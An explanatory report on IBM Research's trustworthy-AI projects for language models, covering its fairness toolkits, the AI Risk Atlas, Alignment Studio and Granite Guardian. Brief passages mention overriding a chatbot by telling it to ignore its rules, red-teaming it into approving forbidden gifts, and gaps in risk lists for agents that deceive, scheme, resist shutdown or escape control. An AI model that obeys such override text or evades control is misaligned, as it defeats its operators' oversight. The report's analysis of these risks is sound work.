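# IBM Research's trusted AI work on large language models: the AI Risk Atlas, Alignment Studio and Granite Guardian

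## How IBM's trusted AI researchers came to work on language models

IBM Research worked on trustworthy artificial intelligence for years before chatbots became common. Its researchers first wrote free software for checking models that sort loan applications or predict medical costs. In 2023 they turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and this work led to three projects. The AI Risk Atlas is a catalogue of what can go wrong when an organisation uses AI. Alignment Studio is a method for training a language model to follow an organisation's own rules. Granite Guardian is a family of models that flag risky prompts and answers. All three are meant for deployers, the organisations that build applications on language models, as distinct from the companies that train the models.

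Kush Varshney, the central researcher in this work, is an electrical engineer who, according to IBM Research, directs Human-Centered Trustworthy AI research at the company's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Prasanna Sattigeri wrote with Varshney on fairness, explainability and uncertainty before both worked on Alignment Studio, and Aleksandra Mojsilović also moved from the early toolkits to that project. Michael Hind, who had worked on the toolkits too, and Elizabeth Daly co-wrote the Atlas. The group has had several names. Computerworld referred to the "Trusted AI project" in 2019, and a biography of Varshney from about 2023, on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR, calls the department Trustworthy Machine Intelligence.

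### Toolkits for models that predict

Between 2018 and 2021, IBM released four open-source toolkits, each addressing a different concern about predictive models. The first was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, in 2018. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a library for attacking classifiers with doctored inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, and for defending against such attacks. Its team worked mostly at IBM Research in Ireland, so the project was more closely associated with Varshney's group than part of it, though one team member, Ambrish Rawat, later co-wrote the AI Risk Atlas.

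AI Fairness 360 followed in September 2018, and Vanian (2018) covered the launch for Fortune in *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*. The team had built the toolkit that year as a summer project, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. It contained 71 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing bias. AI Explainability 360 came in August 2019 with eight methods for explaining a model's decisions. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) described these methods and gave a guide to choosing among them in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. Uncertainty Quantification 360 came last, in June 2021. Ghosh, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification 360*, wanted developers to attach reliable error bars to a model's predictions and present them in a form users would understand.

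Some of this software did well in the setting it was built for. In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) describe entering a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO ran on applications for home-equity credit. Their entry was far simpler than a language model, consisting of two rules with three conditions each. It predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best models of any kind, and took first place in a test of how well data scientists could predict the model's output from its explanations.

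### A loan decision and a chatbot's answer

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) defines disparate impact as the probability of a favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group divided by the same probability in the advantaged group. If a bank approved loans for 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the disparate impact would be 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. A value of 1 would mean that the bank approved both groups at the same rate.

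One of the toolkit's algorithms, reweighing, removes the gap by giving each combination of group and outcome its own weight in the training data. If approved women count for about 1.21 each and approved men for 0.85, both groups have 51 approvals. Rejected applicants get weights as well, so that each group still totals 100. A developer then trains the lending model on the weighted data. Bellamy and colleagues tried this on real census records, with a high income as the favourable outcome. On records held back for testing, the women's rate minus the men's went from about −0.20 to −0.01.

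All of this depends on two columns in a table, one for the outcome and one for the group. Suppose a man and a woman each ask their employer's chatbot how to prepare for a salary negotiation, and each gets four paragraphs of advice. The log has no "approve" or "reject" to count, and probably no record of sex either. Somebody has to read both answers and decide what makes one favourable, such as its length or a recommendation to ask for more. The wording may also differ if the same two people ask again. The chatbot may also show bias that comparing users would not reveal, such as repeating a slur about some nationality to everyone. Bellamy and colleagues had designed their software so that other programmers could add support for unstructured data such as text, but that would not have supplied a label for which answers were favourable.

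The robustness tools have a similar problem. Nicolae and colleagues define an attack as a small change ρ(x) to an input x that changes the classifier's output, so that C(x + ρ(x)) ≠ C(x). This definition makes sense for a photograph and a fixed list of labels, but a person who wants to misuse a chatbot has no reason to keep the change small. Openly telling the chatbot to ignore its rules is sometimes enough, and someone again has to judge whether the resulting text is harmful.

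Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) give the group's own, overlapping explanation in *AI Risk Atlas*. They write that the toolkits did not at first account for the risks of generative models. They point to the amount of training data, the models' growing complexity and their non-determinism, meaning that the same prompt can produce different answers. The problems people noticed early included attacks through prompts, badly curated training data and hallucination, where a model produces statements that are false or that its sources do not support. New risks were appearing faster than researchers could find ways to measure them.

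The group kept using the toolkit format. In a curriculum vitae from May, Varshney (2026) lists AI Steerability 360, a toolkit for steering the behaviour of language models, among the papers for a July 2026 conference.

### From a language model to a working chatbot

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across an enormous collection. IBM pretrained Granite 4.1, a recent generation of its language models, on about 15 trillion tokens, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

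Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with much of that. Developers train the model further on prompts paired with the answers they want. Preference optimisation usually follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Some developers train a separate model on those pairs to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes SFT followed by several phases of reinforcement learning, some of which use human feedback.

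A deployer has to make the resulting model fit one workplace. *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a chatbot for IBM employees that answers general questions and gives advice, and must respect the company's Business Conduct Guidelines on every subject. If an employee asks whether she may accept concert tickets from a supplier, a model that has not been given the guidelines will offer generally sensible advice, which may not match the policy.

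One remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), leaves the model unchanged. The application searches the guidelines for the passages on gifts and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them. Tuning the model instead requires many examples, and a policy document contains few ready-made questions and answers. Developers therefore have another language model write more, known as synthetic data. Before the launch, colleagues red-team the chatbot, which means they deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. For example, they try to persuade it to approve the tickets or do something more harmful.

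A language model can also read the answers in place of people. With LLM-as-a-judge, a developer writes down a criterion, such as "the answer permits a gift that the policy forbids", and has a language model classify each answer against it. This adds the column missing from the chatbot's log, a yes or no for each answer. The developer can then count the results again, and compute the old ratio if the groups are known, though the count will be only as accurate as the judge. A guardrail model is a separate model that does this kind of judging on live traffic. It checks for a given risk in a prompt before the chatbot receives it, or in an answer before the employee sees it.

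The deployer of the employee chatbot has three jobs. It has to work out which risks, from swearing to leaking a confidential merger plan, matter for this use, and the Atlas gives it a list to start from. It has to tune the model with Alignment Studio until the answers follow company policy. Once employees are using the chatbot, it has to keep checking inputs and outputs with Granite Guardian. The projects have separate papers with some authors in common, and IBM has linked them in places. For example, Bagehorn and colleagues name Guardian as a detector for some of the risks in the Atlas, including social bias.

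### Dates

Two of the projects draw on Granite. Achintalwar and colleagues used a Granite model for their demonstration, and Granite Guardian consists of Granite models with further training. The main events, in order:

- May 2023: IBM introduces watsonx, a suite of products for building AI applications.
- September 2023: IBM announces the Granite language models on the 7th, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *IBM debuts Granite series of hardware-efficient language models* (2023). On the 28th, IBM (2023) makes the first of them generally available through watsonx.
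- February 2024: This is the date on an edition of IBM AI Ethics Board's *Foundation models* (2024), the white paper that became the foundation of the Atlas. Varshney and Hind are among its contributors.
- March 2024: The Alignment Studio paper appears. IEEE Internet Computing, a magazine for engineers, prints it in the autumn.
- February 2025: IBM (2025) releases Granite 3.2, a generation that includes guardrail models.
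- March 2025: The Atlas paper appears, with a set of open-source tools.
- October 2025: IBM releases Granite 4.0, which Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, covers for TechRepublic.
- August 2026: Granite 4.2 is out by the 26th, the date of Ars Technica's *IBM's new Granite 4.2 models ride the wave of interest* (2026).

Granite 4.1 came between the last two, along with Granite Guardian 4.1. IBM's researchers made the Guardian model by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Granite Guardian 4.1 was still the version IBM featured on its product page in November 2026.

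### IBM's commercial interest

IBM gives much of this work away and expects to earn money from it indirectly. TOP500 reported in 2018 that IBM had no plan to make money directly from AI Fairness 360, but wanted to make AI more usable so that customers would spend money with the company. IBM made more direct commercial use of AI Explainability 360. By 2021, Arya and colleagues report, it had built the toolkit into Cloud Pak for Data, one of its commercial platforms, and used it as the base of a paid explainability library with additional proprietary algorithms. IBM also gave up some control of the free versions. It moved the fairness toolkit to LF AI, an independent foundation for open-source AI software, in July 2020, and the foundation took in the explainability toolkit that September.

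The product for the language-model work is watsonx, where customers can use the Granite models, including Guardian. In 2025 IBM Research gave Varshney internal awards for Granite Guardian and for "AI Governance Innovations to watsonx.governance and Open Source". IBM sells watsonx.governance, a part of the suite, for managing AI risk and compliance. IBM also uses trust as a selling point, and opens *Granite trust, safety and security*, the product page that offers Guardian for download, by telling businesses that they need "enterprise-grade trust".

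This is a reason to look closely at who measured it when IBM reports a good result. Recent Granite models, including Guardian 4.1, carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, alter and test them, so outsiders can check many technical claims. Claims about customers are harder to check. Bagehorn and colleagues write that many enterprises have used the Atlas to think through the risks of their AI systems, without naming any of those enterprises.

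## Listing the risks of an AI use with the AI Risk Atlas

The AI Risk Atlas is an organised list of named and defined risks. Bagehorn and colleagues list 95 of them in the July 2025 revision of their paper. A deployer goes through the list, decides which risks matter for the intended use, plans how to address them, and can record why the others do not apply. IBM also offers free software in which a language model makes the first selection of relevant risks.

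### From white paper to catalogue

The Atlas grew out of the AI Ethics Board's white paper on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. IBM announced the white paper on 22 February 2024 (IBM, 2024) and calls the English edition the first version. The Spanish edition, *Modelos fundacionales* (IBM, 2023), is dated February 2023, which is almost certainly a misprint because the text discusses watsonx, which IBM did not introduce until May 2023.

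Much of the Atlas was already in the white paper, often in nearly the same words. The IBM AI Ethics Board treated prompt-based attacks as a single risk, while the Atlas now has ten entries for them. The Atlas has no equivalent of the board's entry on informed consent, which covered training data collected legally but without people's agreement. The board also ended most rows with a warning that businesses could face fines or damage to their reputation. IBM later cut most of these warnings, so the Atlas entries focus more on harm to users and other people.

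The online catalogue probably followed within weeks. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a walk-through of the companion software, shows entries with a creation date of 6 March 2024, although some IBM researchers date the online Atlas to 2023. The first version of the paper, in March 2025, had 67 entries. That month, IBM's *AI agents* (2025) set out the risks of agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions through other software. IBM added agentic risks to the Atlas on 26 June, according to its *What's new for watsonx as a Service*. The July revision of the paper includes 22 of them, along with six new kinds of prompt attack.

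### How IBM sorts the risks

Bagehorn and colleagues sort risks first by where they arise, then by dimension, such as privacy or fairness. The training data category has 16 risks, inference (the stage at which a model processes a prompt) has 18, and output has 21. A non-technical category, with 18 risks, covers law, governance and effects on society. The agentic risks form a fifth category.

The same dimension can appear in several categories, and so can what looks like a single concern. For example, the leak of a confidential merger plan comes under "confidential information in data" if someone tuned the model on the plan, "confidential data in prompt" if an employee pasted it in, and "revealing confidential information" once it appears in an answer. Two agentic entries cover an agent that passes the plan to a user or to another tool. The entries are repetitive, but each suggests a different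 place to intervene, such as cleaning the training data or filtering the answers.

IBM also tags risks as traditional, amplified by generative AI, or specific to it. Data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data, is traditional, data bias is amplified, and hallucination is specific. Agentic risks have separate tags for those that agents amplify and those specific to agents. These tags are judgement calls, and IBM has changed some of them. The Ethics Board classed retraining a model on bad output as new, but the Atlas classes it as amplified. Between March and July 2025, IBM moved deepfakes of people who have not consented from amplified to specific.

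The entry for hallucination shows what a deployer gets for each risk:

- The description covers content that is inaccurate or untruthful "with respect to the model's training data or input". IBM gives lack of faithfulness and lack of groundedness as other names for it.
- The concern is that false output can mislead users and spread further when it ends up in other documents.
- The type is output, and the dimension is robustness.
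- The descriptor is "specific to generative AI".
- An identifier, atlas-hallucination, lets software refer to the entry, and a short tag and a web address go with it.
- The online page adds a public example where IBM has one, and related risks in other taxonomies. Bagehorn and colleagues show two for hallucination: "Confabulation", from the US standards institute NIST, and "Overreliance", from the software security group OWASP.

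Groundedness means that the passages supplied to a model support the claims in its answer. Suppose the employee chatbot quotes last year's gift limit because someone left the old guidelines in its search index. The answer is wrong but faithful to its input, so by IBM's description it is probably not a hallucination. The link to "Overreliance" is also weak, since that risk is about people trusting a model too much and has its own entry in the Atlas.

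The agentic risks are listed below, with some names shortened. Bagehorn and colleagues give the number of risks in each dimension, and the name of the explainability risk comes from a slide in IBM's *Agentic AI*.

| Dimension | Agentic risks |
|---|---|
| Computational inefficiency | Redundant actions |
| Explainability | Unexplainable or untraceable actions |
| Fairness | Discriminatory actions; introducing data bias |
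| Governance | Accountability; compliance; incomplete evaluation; lack of transparency; mitigation and maintenance; reproducibility |
| Privacy | Sharing personal, proprietary or confidential information with users; sharing it with tools |
| Robustness | Attacks on external resources; exploiting a trust mismatch; function-calling hallucination; unauthorised use |
| Societal impact | Effects on the environment, human agency, human dignity and jobs |
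| Value alignment | Misaligned actions; over- or under-reliance on agents |

Several of these, such as the ones on jobs and the environment, restate older entries as they apply to agents. Others have no real equivalent for a chatbot that only writes text. In function-calling hallucination, for instance, an agent calls the wrong piece of software, or the right one with the wrong parameters.

### From a description to a list of risks

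The companion software appeared with the March 2025 paper as Risk Atlas Nexus, and IBM now calls it AI Atlas Nexus. It is a library for the Python programming language, with an online demonstration. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, describe how it works:

1. The deployer writes a short description of the planned use, then chooses a taxonomy and a language model to act as judge. Their example is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and offers advice.
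2. The language model picks out the risks in that taxonomy that seem relevant. Its prompts ask it to reason before it answers, and a person reviews the result. For the medical chatbot, the list includes data privacy, information integrity and confabulation.
3. The user selects a risk, and the software looks it up in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The user sees the definition, related risks in other taxonomies, possible controls, and benchmarks (standard tests) for measuring the risk.
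4. The user can download the results as a file to discuss with colleagues or give to developers.

A control may be an action for people to take or a detector that runs alongside the chatbot, such as Granite Guardian. A separate function drafts answers to the compliance questionnaires that companies often require before a launch. Bagehorn and colleagues also describe GAF-Guard, a set of AI agents that identify the risks of an AI use and then generate monitors for them.

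The language model's judgement matters mostly in the second step. After that, the software follows links that people can inspect in advance. These links rely on two standards. The first is LinkML, a language for describing how data is organised. IBM used it to write an ontology, a schema that sets what kinds of things the database can contain (such as risks, controls and evaluations), which fields each kind has and how they can connect. Programs can convert LinkML data into several other formats, and deployers can add their own risks if they fit the schema.

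The other standard, SSSOM, is a format for tables of correspondences. Each row lists two risks and how closely they match. In IBM's Quickstart, "impact on the environment" is an exact match for NIST's environmental impacts. An evasion attack, which slightly alters an input to make a model err, has a broad match in NIST's information security, meaning the NIST category includes it but is broader. "Toxic output" has two close matches in NIST and a longer list of related entries.

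These correspondences are useful because the taxonomies divide the subject differently. OWASP's list covers the security of applications built on language models. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts risks by subject and, separately, by cause: whether a person or an AI system is responsible, whether the act is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. A company that already files its risks under NIST's headings can keep those headings and still look up the IBM entries. Vejsbjerg and colleagues count nine taxonomies in the software, and IBM's Quickstart loaded 556 risks when run in November 2025.

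### The employee chatbot

Suppose the deployer of IBM's employee chatbot enters this description: "A chatbot that answers employees' general questions and gives workplace advice in line with company rules. Employees may paste in internal documents." The language model might list hallucination, incomplete advice, toxic output and confidential data in prompts as possible risks. It might also list plagiarism, which a compliance officer would remove because IBM's entry on it concerns students.

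The officer then looks up toxic output. From here on the links are real and come from IBM's Quickstart. The Atlas record has no detector or recommended action, but it is linked to two close matches in NIST. The one for dangerous, violent or hateful content has 30 actions, and the one for obscene or abusive content has 14. A looser link leads to hate speech in the taxonomy of ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail models, which has a detector. The mappings therefore give the officer much more than a definition, though perhaps too many actions for a chatbot that might swear at a colleague.

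The Atlas has no good entry for the most important risk here, that the chatbot gives advice that contradicts the company's own rules. Hallucination and incomplete advice come close. "Misaligned actions" mentions guidelines and policies, but it covers agents that take actions. The deployer would probably need to add a risk, such as "advice that conflicts with the conduct guidelines", and connect it to suitable controls.

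Vejsbjerg and colleagues give no figure for how often the language model proposes the right risks. They report more than 5,700 visits to the demonstration, positive informal feedback from users, and strong customer interest after exploratory use with one of IBM's main products, but none of this measures whether the lists are right. The software's download page, IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus*, also refers readers to *Usage Governance Advisor*, a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers on a system that also starts with a use and identifies its risks, benchmarks and mitigations. A useful test would be to have experienced risk officers list the risks for a few dozen uses, then check how many the software finds. Omissions deserve the most attention, because a reviewer can easily delete an irrelevant risk but may not notice a missing one.

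### Errors and gaps

In March 2025, Bagehorn and colleagues wrongly defined "extraction attack" as querying a model to infer sensitive facts about the people in its training data. That is an attribute inference attack, which has its own entry. By July, they had corrected the definition to copying a model by sending it many inputs and training a substitute on the outputs. The old wording still appears elsewhere, for example in PromptRiskDB's *Extraction attack* record. PromptRiskDB imports its risk records from the MIT repository, so the mistake probably spread from IBM to MIT and then to PromptRiskDB.

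In July, the atlas still listed both "lack of training data transparency" and "lack of data transparency". Both concern poor documentation of the data, and they differ mainly in that one comes under training data and the other under governance. The revision also introduced a duplicate. In March, the entry on human agency was about false content that manipulates people. By July, it had almost the same text as the new agentic entry on human agency and no longer mentioned manipulation.

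Some of the mappings are wrong. The Atlas entry on human exploitation is about poor pay and conditions for the workers who help train AI models. IBM's Quickstart classes it as a narrower case of NIST's category for obscene, degrading or abusive content, presumably because a person or program matched the word "exploitation". It also links the "violent crimes" category of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, to groundedness. Each mistake is small, but a deployer who follows such a link will get recommendations for a different problem.

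The Atlas also does not rank risks by likelihood or severity. Its entries have no field for either, so nothing in them marks help with killing people as more serious than plagiarism by students. This is partly justified, because severity depends on the use. A hallucinated drug dose is worse than a hallucinated film title. The software can optionally use a language model to rate severity for a particular use, but the deployer then has to trust another of the model's judgements.

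Sorting risks by where they arise also makes it harder to match them to legal duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bases many of its duties on what a system is for. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants would itself have to gather the relevant entries from training data, output and governance. In the July 2025 revision, Bagehorn and colleagues mention that the companion software supports classifying risk under the Act, which may help.

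The AI Risk Atlas covers the worst outcomes in little detail. A single entry, "dangerous use", covers all use of a model solely to harm people, and it does not mention weapons. NIST and AILuminate both have separate categories for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a deployer can reach those categories through the software.

The Atlas's closest entry to loss of control is "misaligned actions". Its description mentions deception and scheming alongside biased tool choice, and the only concern it states is that such actions can harm people. No entry covers an agent that resists being shut down or escapes its operator's control. The slide in IBM's *Agentic AI* lists "unsupervised autonomy" and "harmful and irreversible consequences", but neither has its own entry. This gap hardly matters for a chatbot that answers questions about gifts, but a company that gives agents access to its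 payment systems would need another source to identify these risks.

### Use and reception

IBM uses the Atlas in its commercial products. In *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance with the new Model Risk Evaluation*, Cassagnol and Hind announced a tool that measures foundation models on some of the Atlas's dimensions so that customers can compare them. IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* lists a questionnaire, added in December 2025, for identifying risks when a company takes on a new AI agent. IBM's *Concepts*, part of the software's documentation, repeats the claim that many enterprise customers have used the Atlas, again without saying how many or naming any.

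There is a little evidence that organisations outside IBM use the Atlas. Credo's Unified Control Framework, whose risks IBM includes in the software, credits "IBM, 2024" in its entry on dangerous or violent content. Nemko Digital, a consultancy, praises the Atlas for giving technical teams, business leaders and risk staff a shared language. But Nemko promotes AI governance to businesses and hosts IBM's slides on agentic risk, so its praise has little value as an independent assessment.

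## Tuning a model to an organisation's own rules with Alignment Studio

A deployer may face risks that the AI Risk Atlas does not list, such as a chatbot giving advice that conflicts with the company's conduct guidelines. IBM proposes Alignment Studio as a way to deal with such risks. Achintalwar and colleagues turn a policy document into training examples, tune a language model on them and test whether the model now follows the policy. They use the term "contextual regulations" for any rules that bind a model in a particular setting, including laws, industry standards, company policies and social norms.

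### The case for letting deployers set the rules

Companies that train language models usually tune them to avoid harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as hate speech and profanity. Achintalwar and colleagues argue that this tuning can never cover every case and is sometimes too restrictive. A medical application, for example, should not treat the names of body parts as profanity. A bank may want its chatbot never to mention competitors. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect core socialist values. No public benchmark tests for most of these rules, so deployers need tools to add and check their own rules, and models that are open enough to tune.

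Varshney (2023) makes the political version of this argument in *Decolonial AI Alignment*. Colonial powers altered the values of the people they ruled, and Varshney contends that AI companies do something similar when they treat their own, mostly Western, ethics as universally correct. Even values that sound uncontroversial, such as "helpful" and "harmless", leave open who gets the help and who might be harmed. As an alternative, Varshney borrows a distinction from Hindu thought between common duties and *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties particular to a context. For example, a doctor who believes in telling the truth can still lie to a patient to prevent shock.

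Varshney sets four requirements. Developers must be able to tune the model, values must come from the communities that will use it, those values need not take the form of commandments, and the methods must be affordable. Varshney proposes an open model, a library of small add-ons that each adjust it towards particular values, and a controller that picks add-ons to suit the situation. A 2024 revision refers readers to Alignment Studio for the technical details.

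Alignment Studio adopts only part of this. Varshney wanted to include values expressed in stories, painting and dance, whereas Achintalwar and colleagues start with a written policy and leave fables and folklore for later. Their main example is a large American company's rulebook, not the kind of knowledge that colonialism suppressed.

Achintalwar and colleagues use a footnote to answer the obvious objection that a deployer's rules may be bad. They write that they may not agree with all of their own examples, but that this is the point, because "our personal values are not universal" and they should not impose them on other communities. This is a reasonable reply to a provider that wants to decide for everyone, but it treats the deployer and the community as the same thing. The people who talk to the chatbot may have had no say in their employer's conduct guidelines or their government's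 content laws. The design also has no step for rejecting a policy, so a company could use it to train a chatbot that discourages employees from reporting harassment.

Local authority can be oppressive too. *Value Alignment in the Global South* discusses how social hierarchies in India limit the ability of Dalits and Adivasis, two marginalised groups, to express their own values. Varshney acknowledges caste oppression and cites the view that Hinduism can be separated from it, but a developer still can't tell from this whose values to collect. Peter and Devlin, in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, also object that current methods impose a narrow group's values. Their remedy includes participation, which Alignment Studio leaves to whoever wrote the policy.

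Starting from a written policy at least makes the aim explicit. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on alignment and found that many did not specify what the model was being aligned to, or for whom. Someone who disagrees with how a model tuned on IBM's guidelines behaves can look up the relevant rule and challenge it.

### Turning the guidelines into examples

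The employee chatbot has to follow the Business Conduct Guidelines, a document of 46 pages and about 11,500 words in which Achintalwar and colleagues count 306 enforceable policies. Training a model on the raw text would teach it the vocabulary, but the text doesn't contain enough for the model to learn how to apply the policies. Framers, the first of Alignment Studio's three components, therefore turns the document into two kinds of example.

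Instruction data consists of tasks with answers. The researchers began with the document's topics, paragraphs, questions and answers, and call-out boxes. These gave them only two kinds of task, summarising and answering questions, so they had large models such as Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B write a larger and more varied set of examples. This produced 100,000 synthetic examples. The researchers removed malformed ones and set a small share aside for testing, which left about 76,000 for training.

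Scenario data describes situations that comply with a policy, violate it, or need more information to judge. In one compliant scenario, a good friend asks Asha about a confidential IBM deal and she politely declines to answer. In a non-compliant version, she might name the client. Pairs like this show a model the difference between complying with a policy and violating it. Ambiguous cases could teach it to say that it needs more information, which the researchers consider essential. People write a few scenarios by hand, and a language model then writes many more for every policy in the document.

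A language model can write thousands of training examples and still miss a subject the guidelines cover. To catch such gaps, the researchers propose an ontology, here a map of the people, organisations and relations that matter to the guidelines, extended with facts from public databases such as Wikidata. Developers can then check that each term and relation in the ontology appears at least once in the training data. The ontology also helps with rules that rely on outside knowledge, such as the rule that IBM employees may not work for a competitor, because the guidelines do not list every competitor.

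Requiring a term to appear at least once is a weak test, because "supplier" could appear in a hundred examples about invoices and in none about gifts. The check also doesn't show whether the synthetic answers are right. A well-written answer with the wrong gift limit would probably remain after malformed examples are removed.

### Weighing one rule against another

The second component, Instructors, tunes the model by SFT, reinforcement learning or both. It also has to deal with conflicting rules, which may even be the laws of two countries. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment* (2026), Jack Boeglin discusses the difficulty of aligning AI with differing legal regimes.

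The proposed solution is to train a separate reward model for each value, which scores how well an answer respects it, and to give each value a weight. Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, write the total reward as

c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ,

where each r is a score and each c is the weight of that value. This total then serves as the score for reinforcement learning.

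Suppose an employee asks the chatbot to summarise a client's contract for a public talk. A full summary might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for confidentiality, and a guarded one 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the guarded summary scores higher overall, at 0.70 against 0.55. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and confidentiality 0.2, the full summary scores higher, at 0.76 against 0.58. Weighted averaging works for preferences, such as brevity against detail, but it suits prohibitions poorly, because most companies would not want a very helpful answer to make up for leaking a client's secrets.

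Achintalwar and colleagues described this mechanism but did not test it. They add that Instructors can infer the weights from the context, and cite Dognin and colleagues, who tested something narrower. Dognin's team tuned five copies of a 12-billion-parameter model, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each copy scored higher on the classifier used to train it. For loyalty, the average probability of a conforming answer rose from 74% to 98%. Another model then combined the five answers into one reply, using a profile of how much the user cared about each value. These replies were generally closer to the reference answers in the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of annotated questions and replies, than those of the original model or of Llama 2 models given only instructions and examples in the prompt.

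This is weak evidence for Alignment Studio. The system received the user's priorities rather than inferring them, and none of the five values was a company rule. The combining model had also trained on about 91,000 examples from the same corpus, so it may simply have learned the style of the reference answers. When the researchers had a Llama 2 model combine the five answers without this training, the result scored lowest of all. The measure was ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, so "you may send it" scores well against a reference answer of "you may not send it".

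Later work addresses both parts of the problem. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) also starts with five tuned moral agents, but splits their answers into small moral units before combining them. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) found that a context-aware system may not prefer an action even when every moral theory it consults ranks that action higher. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in every group can reverse when the groups are combined, and attribute the fault to methods that ignore context. They may be right, but a compliance officer would struggle to explain such a result to an employee.

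### Comparing the tuned and untuned models

The third component, Auditors, checks whether the tuning worked. The developer first runs the model on a small set of test cases chosen for the policy. Red-teamers then put the same prompts to the tuned model and an untuned one, and grade both answers for qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to the policy. Achintalwar and colleagues explain what the developer can learn from each outcome:

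- If both models answer well, the question was too easy to need tuning.
- If the untuned model answers better, the tuning has probably done damage, through poor training data or conflicting values.
- If only the tuned model follows the policy, the prompt shows why tuning was worthwhile.
- If neither model follows the policy, the developer needs more or better examples of that rule.

The graded answers feed into the next round of tests and training. The researchers want this to continue for as long as people use the chatbot.

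In the researchers' clearest example, an employee whose brother has a generative AI start-up asks what kinds of insider information about IBM's new venture fund are all right to send him, assuming that some are. The untuned model explains what inside information is but never answers the question. The tuned model starts with "None", explains that the ban includes family members, and suggests consulting IBM's lawyers if in doubt. The researchers judge this answer correct but would like it to include more detail from the policy.

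Both models had RAG in this demonstration. The untuned model's reply reads like a definition from the guidelines, so it had probably received a relevant passage and failed to apply it. That is a good reason to tune a weak model, but a strong current model would probably notice the false assumption without tuning.

Another example is less convincing. An employee asks for a plan for dividing time between IBM work and volunteering as an open-source developer, and for advice on what to be careful about. The untuned model's reply includes a warning that too much volunteering could affect performance at work. The tuned model's entire reply is "Consult IBM's Open Source Participation Guidelines and follow them." Achintalwar and colleagues prefer the tuned answer, which does point to the relevant policy. But it does not include the plan the employee asked for, and the researchers wanted a general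 assistant that respects the rules while it helps with other things.

These examples, and one about buying software, are the only results in the paper. The researchers tuned the model only by SFT on instruction data, and did not report how often either model followed the policy.

### The follow-up experiment

Later in 2024, some of the same researchers automated the whole process and produced scores, in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024). Their software split the guidelines into 78 passages, and Mixtral 8x7B wrote questions about each passage and answered them from it. For preference optimisation, Mixtral wrote questions with two answers, one faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. The process generated 123,000 samples for SFT and 164,000 for DPO, including those held back for testing. The researchers used the rest to tune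 Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained all of its weights, which Varshney had considered too expensive for most deployers.

They repeated the experiment with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Varshney, a co-author, had earlier criticised Anthropic's use of the declaration in Claude's constitution as an example of moral universalism.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the Mistral model further on the raw text and let it use RAG. Another language model, Prometheus 2, then judged pairs of answers for faithfulness and relevance. The figures below are each model's average win rate against the other four.

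| Version of the Mistral model | Conduct guidelines | Human rights declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text, with RAG | 0.524 | 0.497 |
| SFT, with RAG | 0.389 | 0.492 |
| SFT and DPO, with RAG | 0.390 | 0.478 |
| SFT | 0.603 | 0.649 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.615 | 0.640 |

The tuned models without RAG did best on both documents. On the guidelines, the averages exaggerate their lead because two of their four opponents were the tuned models with RAG, which did badly. In direct comparisons with the raw-text model, the version with SFT and DPO won 59% of the time when its answer came first in the judging. When the raw-text model's answer came first, the raw-text model won 45% of the time. Synthetic examples seem better than raw text, but not by much.

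DPO changed the average win rate only slightly, raising it on the guidelines and lowering it on the declaration. Padhi and colleagues nevertheless write that the DPO version without RAG did best on every measure for both documents. DPO may have had little effect because its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, was only a hundredth of that used for SFT.

The test has larger problems. Its questions came from the same generator and the same passages as the training data, so a model could do well by memorising answers. The test does not show how the model would handle a situation the examples do not cover. The researchers also had no people grade the answers, because they considered human studies infeasible.

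The poor results with RAG surprised the researchers, especially because they persisted when the model received exactly the right passage. They suspect that what the model had learned conflicted with the passage. The SFT examples may also have contributed, because they paired questions directly with answers and so would have given the model no practice at using a passage in the prompt. RAG also supplied only one passage per question, while an employee who asks about a gift from a supplier who is also a relative may need two.

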